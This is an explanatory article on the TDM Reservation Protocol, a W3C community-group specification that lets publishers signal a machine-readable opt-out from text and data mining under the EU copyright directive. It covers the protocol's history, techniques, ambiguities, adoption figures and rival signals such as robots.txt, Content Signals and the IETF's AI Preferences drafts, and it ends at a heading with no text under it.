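# The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep): a machine-readable opt-out from text and data mining

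## The EU mining exception and the origins of TDMRep

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) is a technical specification for a machine-readable notice that publishers can attach to digital content. Publishers use the notice to reserve the right to text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, trends and correlations. A group drawn mostly from publishing wrote the specification between 2021 and 2024 in a forum hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. Interest in TDMRep grew with generative AI because developers train their models on text and images collected from the web, and because the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations.

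### Why mining needs an exception

Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or statistical patterns. Anyone may read a thousand newspaper articles and count how often a minister's name appears. Software that does the same must first download the articles, and it normally stores them and converts them to plain text. Each of those steps makes a copy, and the right to copy belongs to the rightsholder. *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)* (Laurent Le Meur, 2024), the current text of the specification, starts from the premise that mining web content requires reproduction, and that reproduction requires authorisation. A project that reads millions of pages cannot practically ask every rightsholder, so its mining is unlawful unless the law provides an exception.

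The EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, libraries and museums, when they mine for scientific research. Rightsholders cannot opt out of this exception, and Article 7 prevents them from overriding it by contract.

Article 4 allows anyone with lawful access to a work to mine it for any purpose, including a commercial one. Paragraph 1, reproduced in full in W3C's late-2025 slides *TDM Reservation Protocol*, provides an exception to the general reproduction right and to the separate rights in databases, computer programs and press publications. TDMRep relies on the condition in paragraph 3, which says the exception applies only if rightsholders have not expressly reserved the use of their works "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable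 means". The machine-readable example refers to content that is publicly available online. Mining is therefore permitted unless the publisher reserves its works, in which case a miner needs a licence or must rely on Article 3 or some other exception.

TDMRep's own documents describe this division a little loosely. Le Meur's summary says that Article 4 concerns mining for purposes "other than scientific research", but the article contains no such limit. EDRLab's *TDMRep & EPUB*, a slide deck from September 2023, goes further and treats an opt-out as void whenever the purpose is scientific research, although it is void only against the institutions named in Article 3. A drug company that mines journal articles for its own laboratory is ordinarily not a research organisation under the directive, so it works under Article 4 and has to respect a reservation.

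Outside the EU, neither exception applies. Le Meur thinks that a publisher's silence there cannot count as permission, and that relying on fair use or a similar rule is uncertain because courts decide it case by case. This is a rightsholder's reading of foreign law, and AI developers in the United States would dispute it. But it explains why the group hoped for users beyond Europe. The same notice can carry a contact address and licence terms, which are useful wherever a miner wants permission.

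### Three national versions of the reservation

A directive binds member states to a result but leaves the wording to them. The directive is not entirely clear about what form the reservation must take. "Such as" in Article 4(3) suggests that machine-readable means are one example among several, but under recital 18 in the preamble they are the only appropriate means for content online. National legislatures resolved this in different ways.

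Germany followed the recital in section 44b of its Copyright Act, under which a reservation for works accessible online is effective only if it is machine-readable. Poland, which transposed the directive in 2024, requires both a machine-readable format and metadata. Slovakia does not require any particular form. A plain sentence in a website's terms of use might therefore be enough in Slovakia, but probably not in Poland. In Germany, its effect would depend on the meaning of "machine-readable", which the courts have not settled. A publisher whose site is open to readers across the Union has good reason to try to meet the strictest of these rules, for example with a structured signal such as TDMRep's.

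### Crawlers and robots.txt

The software that receives an opt-out signal is usually a crawler, a program that fetches web pages and follows their links to gather content for a search engine, an archive or an AI company. Since the 1990s, site owners have addressed crawlers through robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. Each block of the file applies to a named crawler or to all crawlers, and lists the paths they may or may not fetch. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises the internet's protocols, published the format as RFC 9309 in 2022. Compliance is voluntary, since the file does not block anything. The file also identifies crawlers by name, so a publisher who wants to keep out all AI training must list every relevant crawler and keep adding new ones. If a company uses a single crawler for both search and training, the file cannot separate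 the two. EDRLab gave TDMRep's objective as "blocking a class of robots, not one specific robot", with a signal that applies to mining regardless of who does it.

### From a 2021 proposal to the 2024 report

Le Meur works at EDRLab, a digital publishing organisation based in France. He proposed the group on 18 January 2021, and W3C opened it two days later. W3C's *Call for Participation in TDM Reservation Protocol Community Group* (2021) lists Giulia Marangoni of the Italian publishers' association AIE among the supporters. She became the group's first co-chair alongside Le Meur. Under the charter published by W3C, the group expected to produce a specification by June 2021 and could close at the end of that year.

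Twelve people took part in the first call, and W3C's *Minutes of the kickoff meeting* (2021) end with a postscript inviting "TDM actors", the people who do the mining, to join. Few seem to have done so. EDRLab counted 45 members in September 2023, mostly from publishing. Rightsholders wrote the rules with few TDM actors in the group, which is a weakness by the specification's own standard, because Le Meur's introduction calls for a solution that rests on a consensus between the two groups.

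The minutes on the group's page, W3C's *Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol Community Group*, show that members consistently preferred simple designs. They borrowed the path-matching rules of robots.txt because they expected fuller pattern languages to lead to faulty implementations. An early draft had a third value for the signal, meaning "reserved, but a licence is available". In September 2021 they dropped it and used the presence of a link to licensing terms to indicate the same thing. In October, Cairn.info, a French platform for academic journals, demonstrated a tagged website, and the French company Seraphin.legal showed a scraper that followed the tags.

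The first final report, *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)* (Le Meur, 2022), came out on 16 February 2022. It set out three places for the opt-out signal: the header a server sends with each file, a single file covering a whole site, and the code of a web page. The group then went quiet, and on 6 March 2023 an automatic W3C notice, *Planning to close Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol Community Group* (2023), gave members ten days to offer compelling reasons for keeping the group open.

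It stayed open, and by that September EDRLab was reporting new interest "triggered by the growth of generative AI". All three techniques in the 2022 report depend on a web server or a web page, but an ebook leaves the publisher's server and circulates as a file. Some book publishers, including the French house Actes Sud, therefore wanted the reservation inside the file. A second version, dated 2 February 2024, provided for this in EPUB, the standard ebook format. Marangoni (2024) reported to the members that, in the same round of work, representatives of Elsevier, the American Chemical Society and Springer Nature asked for the same in PDF, the format of most journal articles, on behalf of a working group of the scientific publishers' association STM. The third version, of 10 May 2024, added PDF and the older EPUB 2 format. Marangoni (2024) explained that EPUB 2 was added so that publishers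 could apply the protocol to backlist titles.

That third version is the current one. Apart from the new file formats, its changes to the 2022 report are mostly minor. It extends the order of priority among conflicting signals to cover ebooks and PDFs, and it adds a rule that a missing signal at one level does not cancel a signal found at another. As Le Meur had pointed out in April 2021, when there were only three techniques, every mining program has to implement each new one.

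### A report, not a standard

Anyone with a free W3C account may join a Community Group, and the group may publish reports without the approval of W3C's members. A W3C Recommendation, which is what people usually mean by a web standard, must come from a chartered Working Group and pass a review by the membership. TDMRep has not gone through that process. According to the status note in both the 2022 and 2024 texts, the specification "is not a W3C Standard nor is it on the W3C Standards Track". W3C also states on the group's page that Community Groups do not necessarily represent the views of its members or staff.

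Group member Leonard Rosenthol (2022), writing from an Adobe address, objected within hours of the first report's release. He asked whether the group planned to move the text to a Working Group, and said he could not see "how we can reasonably ask anyone to implement a non-normative work". In standards, normative text is text that an implementer must follow to claim conformity.

Le Meur (2022) replied that people should use a specification before it becomes a standard, "and not the reverse", and that formats such as ZIP had spread without an international body's approval. According to Le Meur, the directive makes no technical specification normative and asks only for an appropriate manner of reservation, such as machine-readable means. TDMRep is one such means, so the law supports its use. Le Meur added that W3C approval could come later, once miners and rightsholders had given enough feedback.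 Rosenthol (2022) countered that the text was "just a report", which the EU could not adopt into law, and that ZIP had become the general-purpose container only after IETF and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, had standardised it. Rosenthol did agree that publication would help to show whether the industry supported the idea.

Le Meur and Rosenthol were partly arguing about different people. Le Meur has the stronger argument about what a rightsholder must do, because nothing in Article 4(3) makes a reservation depend on a recognised standard. But the law backs the reservation, not a particular format for it, so a publisher's use of TDMRep does not by itself establish that a miner had to look for a reservation there. Rosenthol was thinking of the miner, who has to write the code and might fairly ask why this format and not another. The word "non-normative" was not quite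 right, though. Most of the specification is normative on its own terms and lists many things that a mining program "MUST" do, but no institution has agreed to those requirements.

### Waiting for the IETF

Since 2025 the group has spent much of its time on that gap, without closing it. At a meeting recorded in W3C's *Notes, April 15th, 2025* (2025), members compared two routes to a formal standard. The W3C route would require chartering a Working Group, which any W3C member can delay with a formal objection. On the ISO route, the PDF Association, an industry body, would take over the text and submit it under a fast-track procedure, while the Community Group would close and its report would be frozen. Members postponed the choice because the IETF had begun work on AI Preferences, a project to extend robots.txt with terms for particular uses of content by AI, and a better robots.txt might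 replace TDMRep's site-wide file.

The TDMRep signal covers all mining or none. Modern search engines also use mining techniques, so on a strict reading, a publisher that reserves everything may be requiring Google to obtain a licence before indexing its pages, which hardly any publisher wants. According to W3C's *Notes, September 30th, 2025* (2025), group members regard robots.txt as the way to let search crawlers back in, but the specification does not mention this arrangement and it "remains subject to interpretation". The chair proposed adding more specific terms to the TDM policy, the linked file that gives a publisher's contact details and licensing conditions. Publishers would then not have to change the many ebooks already in circulation that contain the signal, because those only link to the policy. The group resolved to follow the IETF's work until the end of 2025 and then decide.

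The IETF was running late, with the deadline for one of its main documents moving from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the history page of the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. In March 2026 Le Meur (2026) told members that the IETF draft vocabulary had shrunk to two terms, search and the production of foundation models. He again asked them whether to keep waiting or adopt the three terms used by the network company Cloudflare, which are search, AI input and AI training. The members were divided. Book publishers cared little about the definition of search, since crawlers seldom reach ebooks, and worried more about AI systems that retrieve passages from a book while answering a question. News publishers wanted to be able to refuse AI search as well. The IETF group had set the retrieval question aside for lack of agreement, and in May Le Meur (2026) submitted a proposal to the group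 to reopen it.

This had not led to a fourth version by the autumn. The group's mailing list carried four messages in September 2026, listed by subject in W3C's *public-tdmrep@w3.org from September 2026* (2026). One thread concerned an outdated reference to ODRL, the rights language publishers use to write their TDM policies. The 2024 text uses ODRL 2.2 but cites version 1.1, from 2002.

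## What the specification says and how a crawler should apply it

### Two properties

A TDMRep signal consists of two properties, tdm-reservation and tdm-policy. Le Meur defines tdm-reservation as a boolean. A publisher sets it to 1 to reserve its mining rights under Article 4, or to 0 to let anyone mine the content without asking. If a crawler finds any other value, such as "yes" or 2, it must treat the property as unset.

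An unset value differs from 0. In one scenario in W3C's *Use Cases*, a European newspaper publishes no signal. Anyone mining in the EU may then go ahead, but a miner elsewhere has to ask the newspaper for permission. If the newspaper publishes a 0, neither has to ask. A typing error can also make a publisher lose its opt-out, at least under the protocol. If the newspaper writes "yes" instead of 1, a compliant crawler in the EU will treat its articles as open to mining.

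The optional tdm-policy property holds the web address of a TDM policy, either a page for people to read or a JSON file (structured text) for software. A crawler may consult the policy to find out how to get a licence, but it does not have to. If the address doesn't work or the file is malformed, the reservation still applies and the crawler must treat the terms as unknown. In its September 2025 notes, W3C's TDMRep group insisted that a reservation value of 1 is a "RIGHTS-RESERVED signal" and not a ban on mining. A miner with a licence can still proceed, as can a university relying on Article 3.

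### Where a publisher can put the signal

The broadest technique is a file named tdmrep.json in the /.well-known directory of a website, a conventional place for information about a whole site. The file is a list of rules, each with a path, a reservation value and, if the publisher wants one, a policy address:

```
[
  {
    "location": "/journal/",
    "tdm-reservation": 1,
    "tdm-policy": "ADDRESS-OF-POLICY"
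  }
]
```

W3C's *Technique based on a well known file hosted on the origin server* recommends this method for any type of content, since it requires no server configuration, only permission to write to that one directory. If the file is missing, the crawler still has to check for signals in the headers and documents it fetches. The specification could easily mislead a programmer into skipping those checks, because it treats a missing file as a sign that the server "does not implement this protocol".

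The HTTP header is the block of technical information that a server sends ahead of each file. A publisher adds the same properties there:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-type: application/pdf
tdm-reservation: 1
tdm-policy: ADDRESS-OF-POLICY
```

The HTTP header suits a newspaper with its own technical team, according to EDRLab's *TDMRep*, because the team can write fine-grained rules for different content. A crawler can also request the header alone and read its value before downloading the content. Le Meur's text calls the header the preferred technique, partly because Spawning, a company that ran opt-out tools for AI developers, had built it into its programming interface. That reason is out of date, as *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) reports that Spawning apparently ceased operations in summer 2025.

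The group's own guide, W3C's *Technique based on http headers*, gives sample settings for the Apache and nginx web servers that send a field called "TDM-a". The specification does not define this field, so a publisher that copied the settings would send a header that compliant crawlers do not have to recognise.

Authors who cannot configure the server can put the properties in a web page's HTML meta tags. EDRLab gives the example of a blogger on Medium, whose editing tool could insert them. The specification has no rule extending these tags to images on the page, which are separate files with their own addresses.

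Ebooks and PDFs carry the signal inside the file, under the slightly different names tdm:reservation and tdm:policy. In an EPUB, the publisher adds these properties to the package document, which also holds the title and author. They apply to the whole book, so a publisher cannot reserve only the photographs. In a PDF, the properties go into the XMP metadata, a standard block of descriptive information. EDRLab notes that the group has not studied image, audio or video formats. A photographer can reserve a JPEG through the site file or the header, but the protocol has no agreed way to put the reservation in the image file itself. More techniques may be added. In March 2026 Le Meur told members that Sebastian Posth would present a proposal for storing opt-outs in a decentralised registry.

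### Gaps in the PDF rules

The specification's section on PDF is short, and the PDF Association has found fault with much of it. Le Meur warns there that a validator for PDF/A, the archival form of PDF, will report errors if a file contains TDMRep properties. Wyatt (2026), in *Using TDMRep to license AI mining of PDFs*, corrects this on the association's behalf. Files in the three older versions of PDF/A pass validation if they also include a short description of the TDMRep properties, for which the association offers a free template. Files in PDF/A-4, the newest version, pass without this description.

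A more serious problem is that the specification says the properties cover "every page in the document", but a PDF can also contain attached files and other resources that are not pages. Wyatt says the signal covers all of them. An image inside a PDF can also have its own XMP metadata, perhaps left over from an earlier document, and the specification has no rule for an image marked 0 in a document marked 1. Wyatt recommends that software ignore every TDMRep signal except the one for the whole document, and that publishers repeat the signal in each attached file in case someone extracts the file.

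Some PDFs also encrypt their metadata along with their text. A crawler without the key cannot see the reservation, so Wyatt advises publishers to leave the metadata readable. All this advice is sensible, but it comes from the PDF Association, and a crawler can comply with the 2024 specification without following it.

### Which signal wins

Publishers are supposed to choose one technique, but many will end up with several because different people run the website and produce the files. The specification therefore sets the order in which a crawler checks them. The crawler must look for the site file before it starts scraping, then check the header of each response, and finally check the metadata inside each HTML, EPUB or PDF file. A value found later overrides an earlier one, and a missing value leaves the earlier one in place.

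The signal closest to the work takes priority. In *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI*, Dinzinger, Heß and Granitzer (2024) describe the same hierarchy for opt-outs in general and point out that an author on a shared platform may control a page or an image but not the whole site.

Suppose a publisher has a PDF in its /journal/ directory. The site file reserves that directory and links to policy A. The server sends a 0 with every PDF, and this PDF's metadata contains a 1 but no policy link. The crawler's record would change as follows.

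| Step | Signal found | Reservation after this step | Policy after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site file | 1, policy A | 1 | A |
| HTTP header | 0, no policy | 0 | A (not used while the value is 0) |
| PDF metadata | 1, no policy | 1 | A |

The publisher has reserved its rights in the PDF, and policy A applies. A crawler that read only the header would have concluded that the rights were not reserved and mined the file. If the production department had linked to a different policy, B, in the metadata, B would have replaced A. CHORUS (2025) explains in slides on metadata for scholarly publishers that a PDF can point to the same policy as the website or to a different one.

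Policy A still applies only because a missing value does not reset anything. In the specification's own examples, a reservation without a policy means that no licence is available. The production department may have meant that, but under this rule it cannot withdraw policy A by leaving the link out. It would have to give the PDF its own entry in the site file, with no policy, and put that entry above the one for the directory.

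The result also depends on where the crawler finds the PDF. If a reader uploads a copy to another website that has no signals of its own, only the PDF's metadata remains, unless someone has stripped it. The copy is still reserved, but the link to policy A is lost. A publisher that wants miners to contact it should therefore put the policy address in the PDF as well.

As EDRLab notes, a crawler can check the site file and the header for an opt-out without fetching the content. For a web page, an EPUB or a PDF, however, it also has to download the file, because the metadata inside may change the result.

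### When the order of rules matters

Two rules in the site file can match the same address, as when one covers the whole site and another covers a single directory. The crawler must then use the most specific match. For robots.txt, IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol (REP)* (2022) defines this as the match with the most octets, or bytes. TDMRep borrows much of the surrounding wording but defines the most specific match as "the first in sequence."

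The two definitions can give opposite results. Take a publisher that is happy to have most of its site mined but wants to reserve its archive:

```
[
  { "location": "/", "tdm-reservation": 0 },
  { "location": "/archive/", "tdm-reservation": 1 }
]
```

Suppose a crawler requests /archive/1998/story.html, which matches both the rule for "/" and the rule for "/archive/". If the crawler uses the first match, it applies the rule for "/", reads a 0 and mines the story. If it uses the longest match, it applies the rule for "/archive/" and finds a reservation. If the publisher lists the "/archive/" rule first, both methods find the reservation.

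A note in the specification adds to the confusion by calling the matching notation "subject to interpretation" and referring programmers to Google's guide to robots.txt. Google uses the longest matching path and, where rules conflict, the least restrictive rule. But the note refers to Google's section on matching paths, which deals mostly with wildcards, while the rule about length is under a separate heading. The specification also treats its notes as non-binding.

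As written, the specification makes the first matching rule apply. A programmer could easily choose the longest matching path instead, either by reusing robots.txt code or by reading "most specific" in its ordinary sense. Le Meur's sample file with several rules doesn't settle the question, because its three paths do not overlap. Publishers can avoid the ambiguity by listing the longest paths first. A cautious crawler operator could test both readings and not mine the content if either gives a `tdm-reservation` value of 1.

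### The TDM policy

A publisher that wants software to be able to read its policy writes the policy in ODRL, the Open Digital Rights Language. ODRL is a general vocabulary for stating who may do what with a piece of content and on what conditions, and TDMRep uses a small part of it. Unlike TDMRep, ODRL is a full W3C standard, and has been since 2018 according to *Upcoming*, a W3C notice for a workshop on the language.

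Every TDMRep policy is an "offer", which in ODRL means proposed terms that grant nothing by themselves. The policy names the rightsholder and can give an email address, a postal address, a telephone number and a link to a page about licensing. It also lists one or more permissions, which can cover only the action tdm:mine. Le Meur defines this action in nearly the same words the directive uses to define text and data mining.

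A publisher can attach two duties to the permission: obtainConsent requires the miner to get the rightsholder's agreement first, and compensate requires the miner to pay. The publisher can also limit the permission to research or to non-research purposes. One example in the specification permits tdm:mine with the duty compensate and the purpose tdm:non-research, so anyone may mine the content for non-research purposes if they pay.

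Le Meur marks the two purposes as experimental and expects others may replace them. The group discussed them with countries outside Europe in mind. They have limited use in the EU because a publisher cannot impose either duty on an institution that mines under Article 3.

The policy automates less of the licensing process than Dinzinger and colleagues suggest. Neither of the specification's complete examples includes a price or a means of payment, so a crawler that reads "compensate" can determine only that payment is required. Its operator then has to write an email or follow the link to the licensing page. The policy therefore provides little more than contact details and a few conditions, though these are still useful because finding the right person at a publisher can take longer than agreeing on terms. The policy also can't enforce its conditions. Iannella, who wrote the first version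 of ODRL, said in slides on the language's future that "ODRL can't do Policy enforcement".

Some details still need work. Le Meur (2024) told members in April that ODRL does not define the "target" property, which identifies the collection a permission covers, in detail and that the group might remove it. The version published in May kept the property as an option. The complete fee-paying example has a stray comma after the email address, which makes it invalid JSON. A strict parser would reject the file, so a publisher that copied it unchanged would keep its reservation but lose its offer.

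### One signal for every kind of mining

The reservation has no setting for AI training. A publisher may be glad to let a bank scan its articles for economic trends but object to a company training a language model on them. It still has to send both the same value, 1. Keller compared the vocabularies of the main opt-out systems at the end of 2025 and found that only TDMRep had no category for training. It lacks one because the group designed the signal before generative AI became widespread and meant it to cover the whole Article 4 exception.

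The same breadth causes the difficulty with search engines. W3C's *Goals and Requirements for a Technical Solution* requires that publishers be able to reserve mining rights without affecting how search engines index, list or rank their pages, but the rules for crawlers never included this assurance. In March 2026, Ellie (2026) asked on the W3C group's mailing list for a prominent statement that a reservation does not remove a site from search results, and warned that search companies, many of which also develop AI, might prefer the opposite reading.

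One advantage of using the legal definition unchanged is that the group has not had to decide where search ends and AI begins, a question that has held up the IETF's work. The finer policy terms under discussion would let a publisher permit mining for every purpose except AI training, as in an example from W3C's November 2025 slides, but the current specification has no such term. Even if a later version adds one, crawlers may ignore the policy, so a trend-spotting program that stops after reading the reservation value of 1 would miss the permission.

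### How the design differs from robots.txt

The designers of TDMRep copied parts of robots.txt. According to W3C's *robots for non techies*, they chose a separate syntax so that nobody would confuse a mining reservation with instructions for search indexing.

| | robots.txt | TDMRep |
|---|---|---|
| What it governs | Whether a crawler may fetch a path | Whether anyone may mine the content |
| Whom it addresses | Crawlers by name, or all crawlers | Everyone who mines |
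| If no rule applies | The crawler may fetch the page | Unset: mining allowed in the EU, permission needed elsewhere |
| Licensing contact | None | Optional link to a policy |
| Where it can stand | One file for the site | Site file, header, web page, EPUB or PDF |

The most important difference between TDMRep and robots.txt is that TDMRep covers the use of a text rather than access to it. A robots.txt rule applies only when a crawler requests a page, so a search company that fetches an article with permission can later pass it to its AI division without breaking the rule. A TDMRep reservation applies to the mining itself, so it would also cover mining by the AI division.

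Listing crawlers by name also misses those that, as W3C's group points out, do not use a distinctive name. A robots.txt rule addressed to all crawlers would cover them, but it would also exclude search engines, which few publishers can do without.

A robots.txt file applies only to the server that hosts it, so a publisher's file does not cover copies of its books or journal articles on a bookseller's site or a file-sharing service. TDMRep metadata in an EPUB or PDF is part of the file, so the reservation is copied with it.

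Both systems rely on the crawler's cooperation. A compliant crawler has to fetch the site file before it starts, read the header of every response and look inside every web page, EPUB and PDF that it downloads. The signal does not block a download, and the protocol does not require the crawler to acknowledge it. A publisher can confirm that its own signals are in place, and its server log can show that a program requested tdmrep.json, but it has no comparable way to check whether the program obeyed the file.

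## Who publishes the signal and who reads it

TDMRep signals are public, so researchers can count the sites that publish them. Observing what crawler operators do with the signals is much harder, and the evidence on it is limited.

### The register of adopters

The W3C group's public register of users, *TDMRep Adopters*, lists 30 academic publishers, including Elsevier, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and IEEE. All 30 link their reservation to a TDM policy, and all but the American Psychological Association publish a tdmrep.json file. The register mentions signals inside PDFs for only two of the 30, Elsevier and the optics publisher Optica, although the American Chemical Society and Springer Nature had also asked for the technique.

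Among trade publishers, Hachette Livre has put the signal on most of its imprints' websites, and Mondadori uses it on two of its own. The Italian group GEMS and Penguin Random House Spain put it in their EPUB files. Penguin Random House Germany puts it in its ONIX records, the data publishers send to booksellers about each title. The specification does not tell crawlers to look in ONIX, so a crawler that followed it exactly would miss a reservation stored only there. The register's newspaper section lists the Chicago Tribune and nine French titles and broadcasters, including Les Echos, Ouest-France and Radio France.

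Distributors may account for more books than any of these. Bookwire in Germany and Edigita in Italy add the signal to every EPUB they distribute, and Casalini Libri does the same for the EPUBs and PDFs in its online store of scholarly books. One distributor's decision can cover the catalogues of many publishers that are not in the register. Atypon and HighWire, which run websites for journal publishers, leave the choice to each client.

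The register shows that large publishers use TDMRep, but it lists only adopters, so it doesn't show what share of all publishers they represent. Only one entry includes an adoption rate. In it, the Finnish Publishers Association estimates that 50% to 80% of the country's trade publishers and 70% of its learning-materials publishers have adopted the protocol. A range as wide as 50% to 80% looks more like an informed guess than a survey result. Both estimates count publishers rather than books, so they don't show how much of each catalogue contains the signal.

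### Elsevier's account

*STM TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)*, a testimonial by Elsevier's head of third-party relationships, Ripamonti, for the scientific publishers' association STM, gives the fullest description of one publisher's work. Elsevier first sorted its content by type and agreed on the policy with the departments concerned. It then set up the site file, added HTTP headers and meta tags to web pages, and began embedding the signal in new and old PDFs, EPUBs and XML files. It also deposits the signal with Crossref, the registry through which scholarly publishers share data about their articles. All the signals link to one policy page, so Elsevier can revise its terms without changing the files.

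Ripamonti advises other publishers to start on metadata early, because it takes longest, and to allow plenty of time for internal agreement on the policy. The technical work was straightforward by comparison, and free or cheap tools can handle it. A publisher that uses every technique has to keep them all consistent, because an outdated value in a header or an old PDF would override the site file, even though Ripamonti calls that file a "single, authoritative source" for policy information.

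Elsevier reports "an uptick in interactions" with companies and researchers who mine text, and Ripamonti takes this as confirmation that they are reading the signal as intended. The testimonial includes no figures and no miners' names. Enquiries suggest that someone saw the reservation, perhaps by finding the policy page, but they are not evidence that any crawler left an article unmined. Operators who ignore reservations are also unlikely to contact Elsevier.

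### Counts of websites

An early count found almost nothing. In 2024, Dinzinger and Granitzer searched data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages widely used for AI training, and found a TDMRep file on only 45 hosts, according to Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, runs a monitor of news publishers' sites. The monitor lists six of 502 sites (1.2%) as having a `/.well-known/tdmrep.json` file: Ouest-France, Le Figaro, France24, Le Parisien, the Chicago Tribune and IPTC itself. The W3C group's register is incomplete even for the French press, since it omits Le Figaro and France24 and lists only page metadata for Ouest-France.

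A later overview, IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, reports nine sites with the file. It also reports much wider use of robots.txt, where about half of the publishers block at least one AI crawler and 38.1% block OpenAI's GPTBot. Eight of the nine TDMRep sites also block an AI crawler in robots.txt, which suggests that these publishers treat TDMRep as a supplement to it. IPTC checks only whether the file exists, not yet the value inside, so its count would include a site that published a 0 to allow mining.

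Lawenda's count, from October 2026, is by far the largest. Lawenda took every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September, added Polish domains from older crawls and links, and visited them all. 3,445,751 sites responded. From each one, the crawler collected robots.txt, the TDMRep file, the home page's headers and meta tags, and two newer files that some sites use to address AI systems.

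Lawenda found an opt-out from AI training on 45,837 sites, about 1.3%. The share ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In every country, more than 93% of the opt-outs relied mainly on robots.txt and at most 1.73% relied mainly on TDMRep. This holds even in Poland, where the law requires metadata as well as a machine-readable format. Lawenda found TDMRep files with an opt-out on 1 to 173 domains per country, so the total is at most 693, or about one site in 5,000.

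These lists are biased. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler, CCBot, rarely enters the archive or any list made from it. To measure this bias, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the full Slovak registry. Among reachable sites, 2.94% of those on the Common Crawl list opted out, compared with 4.78% of those not on it. About a third of the country's opt-outs were on sites missing from the list.

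The loss could be larger or smaller than a third for TDMRep. A site that uses only TDMRep should still appear in Common Crawl, but IPTC's figures suggest that such sites are unusual, and news publishers block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, more than any other. Even if Lawenda had missed nine out of ten TDMRep files, the protocol would still be on only about one site in 500.

### Why the register and the counts disagree

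Much of the gap comes from where the researchers looked. None of the web addresses in the register ends in .pl, .cz, .sk, .hu or .de, so Lawenda's crawl would have missed all 30 academic publishers at their listed addresses, most of which end in .org or .com. The crawl also did not cover France, Italy or Finland, where trade publishers and newspapers have adopted the protocol. IPTC looked only at news.

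The methods also miss some signals on the sites they do cover. Lawenda read headers and meta tags from home pages, but a publisher may tag only its articles. IPTC's overview lists TDMRep tags on article pages as unmeasured in one place but describes how IPTC scans for them in another. Neither study opened EPUBs or PDFs, so a novel distributed by Bookwire could contain a valid reservation that neither study counted.

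A count of sites gives a small online shop the same weight as Elsevier, but AI developers care about the amount and quality of text. Longpre and colleagues (2024), cited by Lawenda, audited AI training collections and found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains. Among the domains that supply the most text, the share using TDMRep is probably well above one in 5,000, because the register includes several of the largest journal publishers.

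TDMRep has a real following among scholarly and book publishers, but a program that crawls the general web will almost never encounter it. Crawler operators therefore have little practical reason to support it unless they want books and journals.

Lawenda's data also suggest that opt-outs become common when platforms turn them on by default. The online-shop platform Shoptet produces 78% of all opt-outs in the Czech Republic and 70% in Slovakia because its software writes one into robots.txt by default. Across the platforms studied, default opt-outs reach 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites, while those that owners must switch on reach at most 2.1%. Bookwire and Edigita play a similar role for ebooks. On the web, no platform with Shoptet's reach backs TDMRep in any of the five countries.

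### Whether AI developers read it

The best-documented reader of TDMRep was Spawning, which apparently closed in 2025. *TDM reservation (TDMRep)*, an unsigned reference page for web developers on specification.website, still describes Spawning's service as running. The same page notes that Common Crawl measures how often TDMRep appears, which is different from obeying it.

According to specification.website, no major crawler operator has published a commitment to honour TDMRep like those published for robots.txt. The page does not list the operators its author checked, so the claim is somewhat uncertain. A provider could also respect the signal without saying so, for example by filtering its training data after the crawl.

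A remark by Le Meur, the protocol's editor, supports this. In March 2026 a programmer asked the W3C group how to reserve rights in code stored on GitHub. Le Meur (2026) replied that the group had discussed this with GitHub's team without result, and that one issue was that AI companies "are not adhering" to new ways of expressing an opt-out. This was only one sentence in an email, but Le Meur has followed the protocol since 2021 and would have good reason to mention a company that had adopted it. The enquiries Elsevier received do not contradict the remark, since they may have come from smaller firms looking for a licence.

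A controlled test would be better evidence than either. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *Do generative AI assistants respect robots.txt?* (Lopez-Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) study how crawlers behave towards robots.txt. Lawenda proposes experiments on sites that researchers control, to test whether crawlers respect each form of opt-out.

Such an experiment would be harder for TDMRep. A server log shows when a crawler fetches a page that robots.txt forbids, but not what the operator does with a page after downloading it. To detect a violation of TDMRep, a researcher would have to publish distinctive text with a reservation and look for traces of it in a later model. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the operator had complied.

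### Content Signals, RSL and the IETF drafts

Other opt-out signals have more support, mostly because they build on robots.txt. Cloudflare, whose network delivers a large number of websites, introduced Content Signals in September 2025. A site owner adds a line to robots.txt that permits or refuses each of three uses: search, AI input and AI training. Shoptet's default line allows search and refuses training. As a result, Content Signals account for 81% of the Czech opt-outs in Lawenda's count and 75% of the Slovak ones.

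A group of mostly American publishers launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL) in 2025. It is closer to TDMRep's policy file, describing licence and payment terms in XML that a site can link to from robots.txt. Keller found that RSL had the widest vocabulary of any system at the end of 2025, including a term for storing content in an AI system's retrieval index. Few news sites use it so far. IPTC found RSL licences on two, fewer than had a TDMRep file.

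TDMRep is also no longer the only protocol for reserving rights under Article 4. Cloudflare declares in its text for Content Signals that any restriction is an express reservation under that article, and RSL's optional default terms contain the same declaration, as Keller points out. A publisher can thus claim the same right through robots.txt and set different rules for training and search.

The IETF's AI Preferences group has been working on a formal standard for the same file. Its draft *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) adds a Content-Usage line with an optional path and a preference. A second draft defines what the preferences mean. The first version of that draft included a broad category modelled on the directive's definition of text and data mining, which would have closely matched a TDMRep reservation. Some members thought the category would restrict too many legitimate uses, while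 others wanted it as protection against unforeseen AI uses. The chairs removed the category at the end of 2025, along with other disputed terms.

*AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still warned in August that the draft did not reflect the group's consensus. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group has since come close to agreeing on definitions of training and search but remains divided over what AI systems do with content after training.

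### The training token of October 2026

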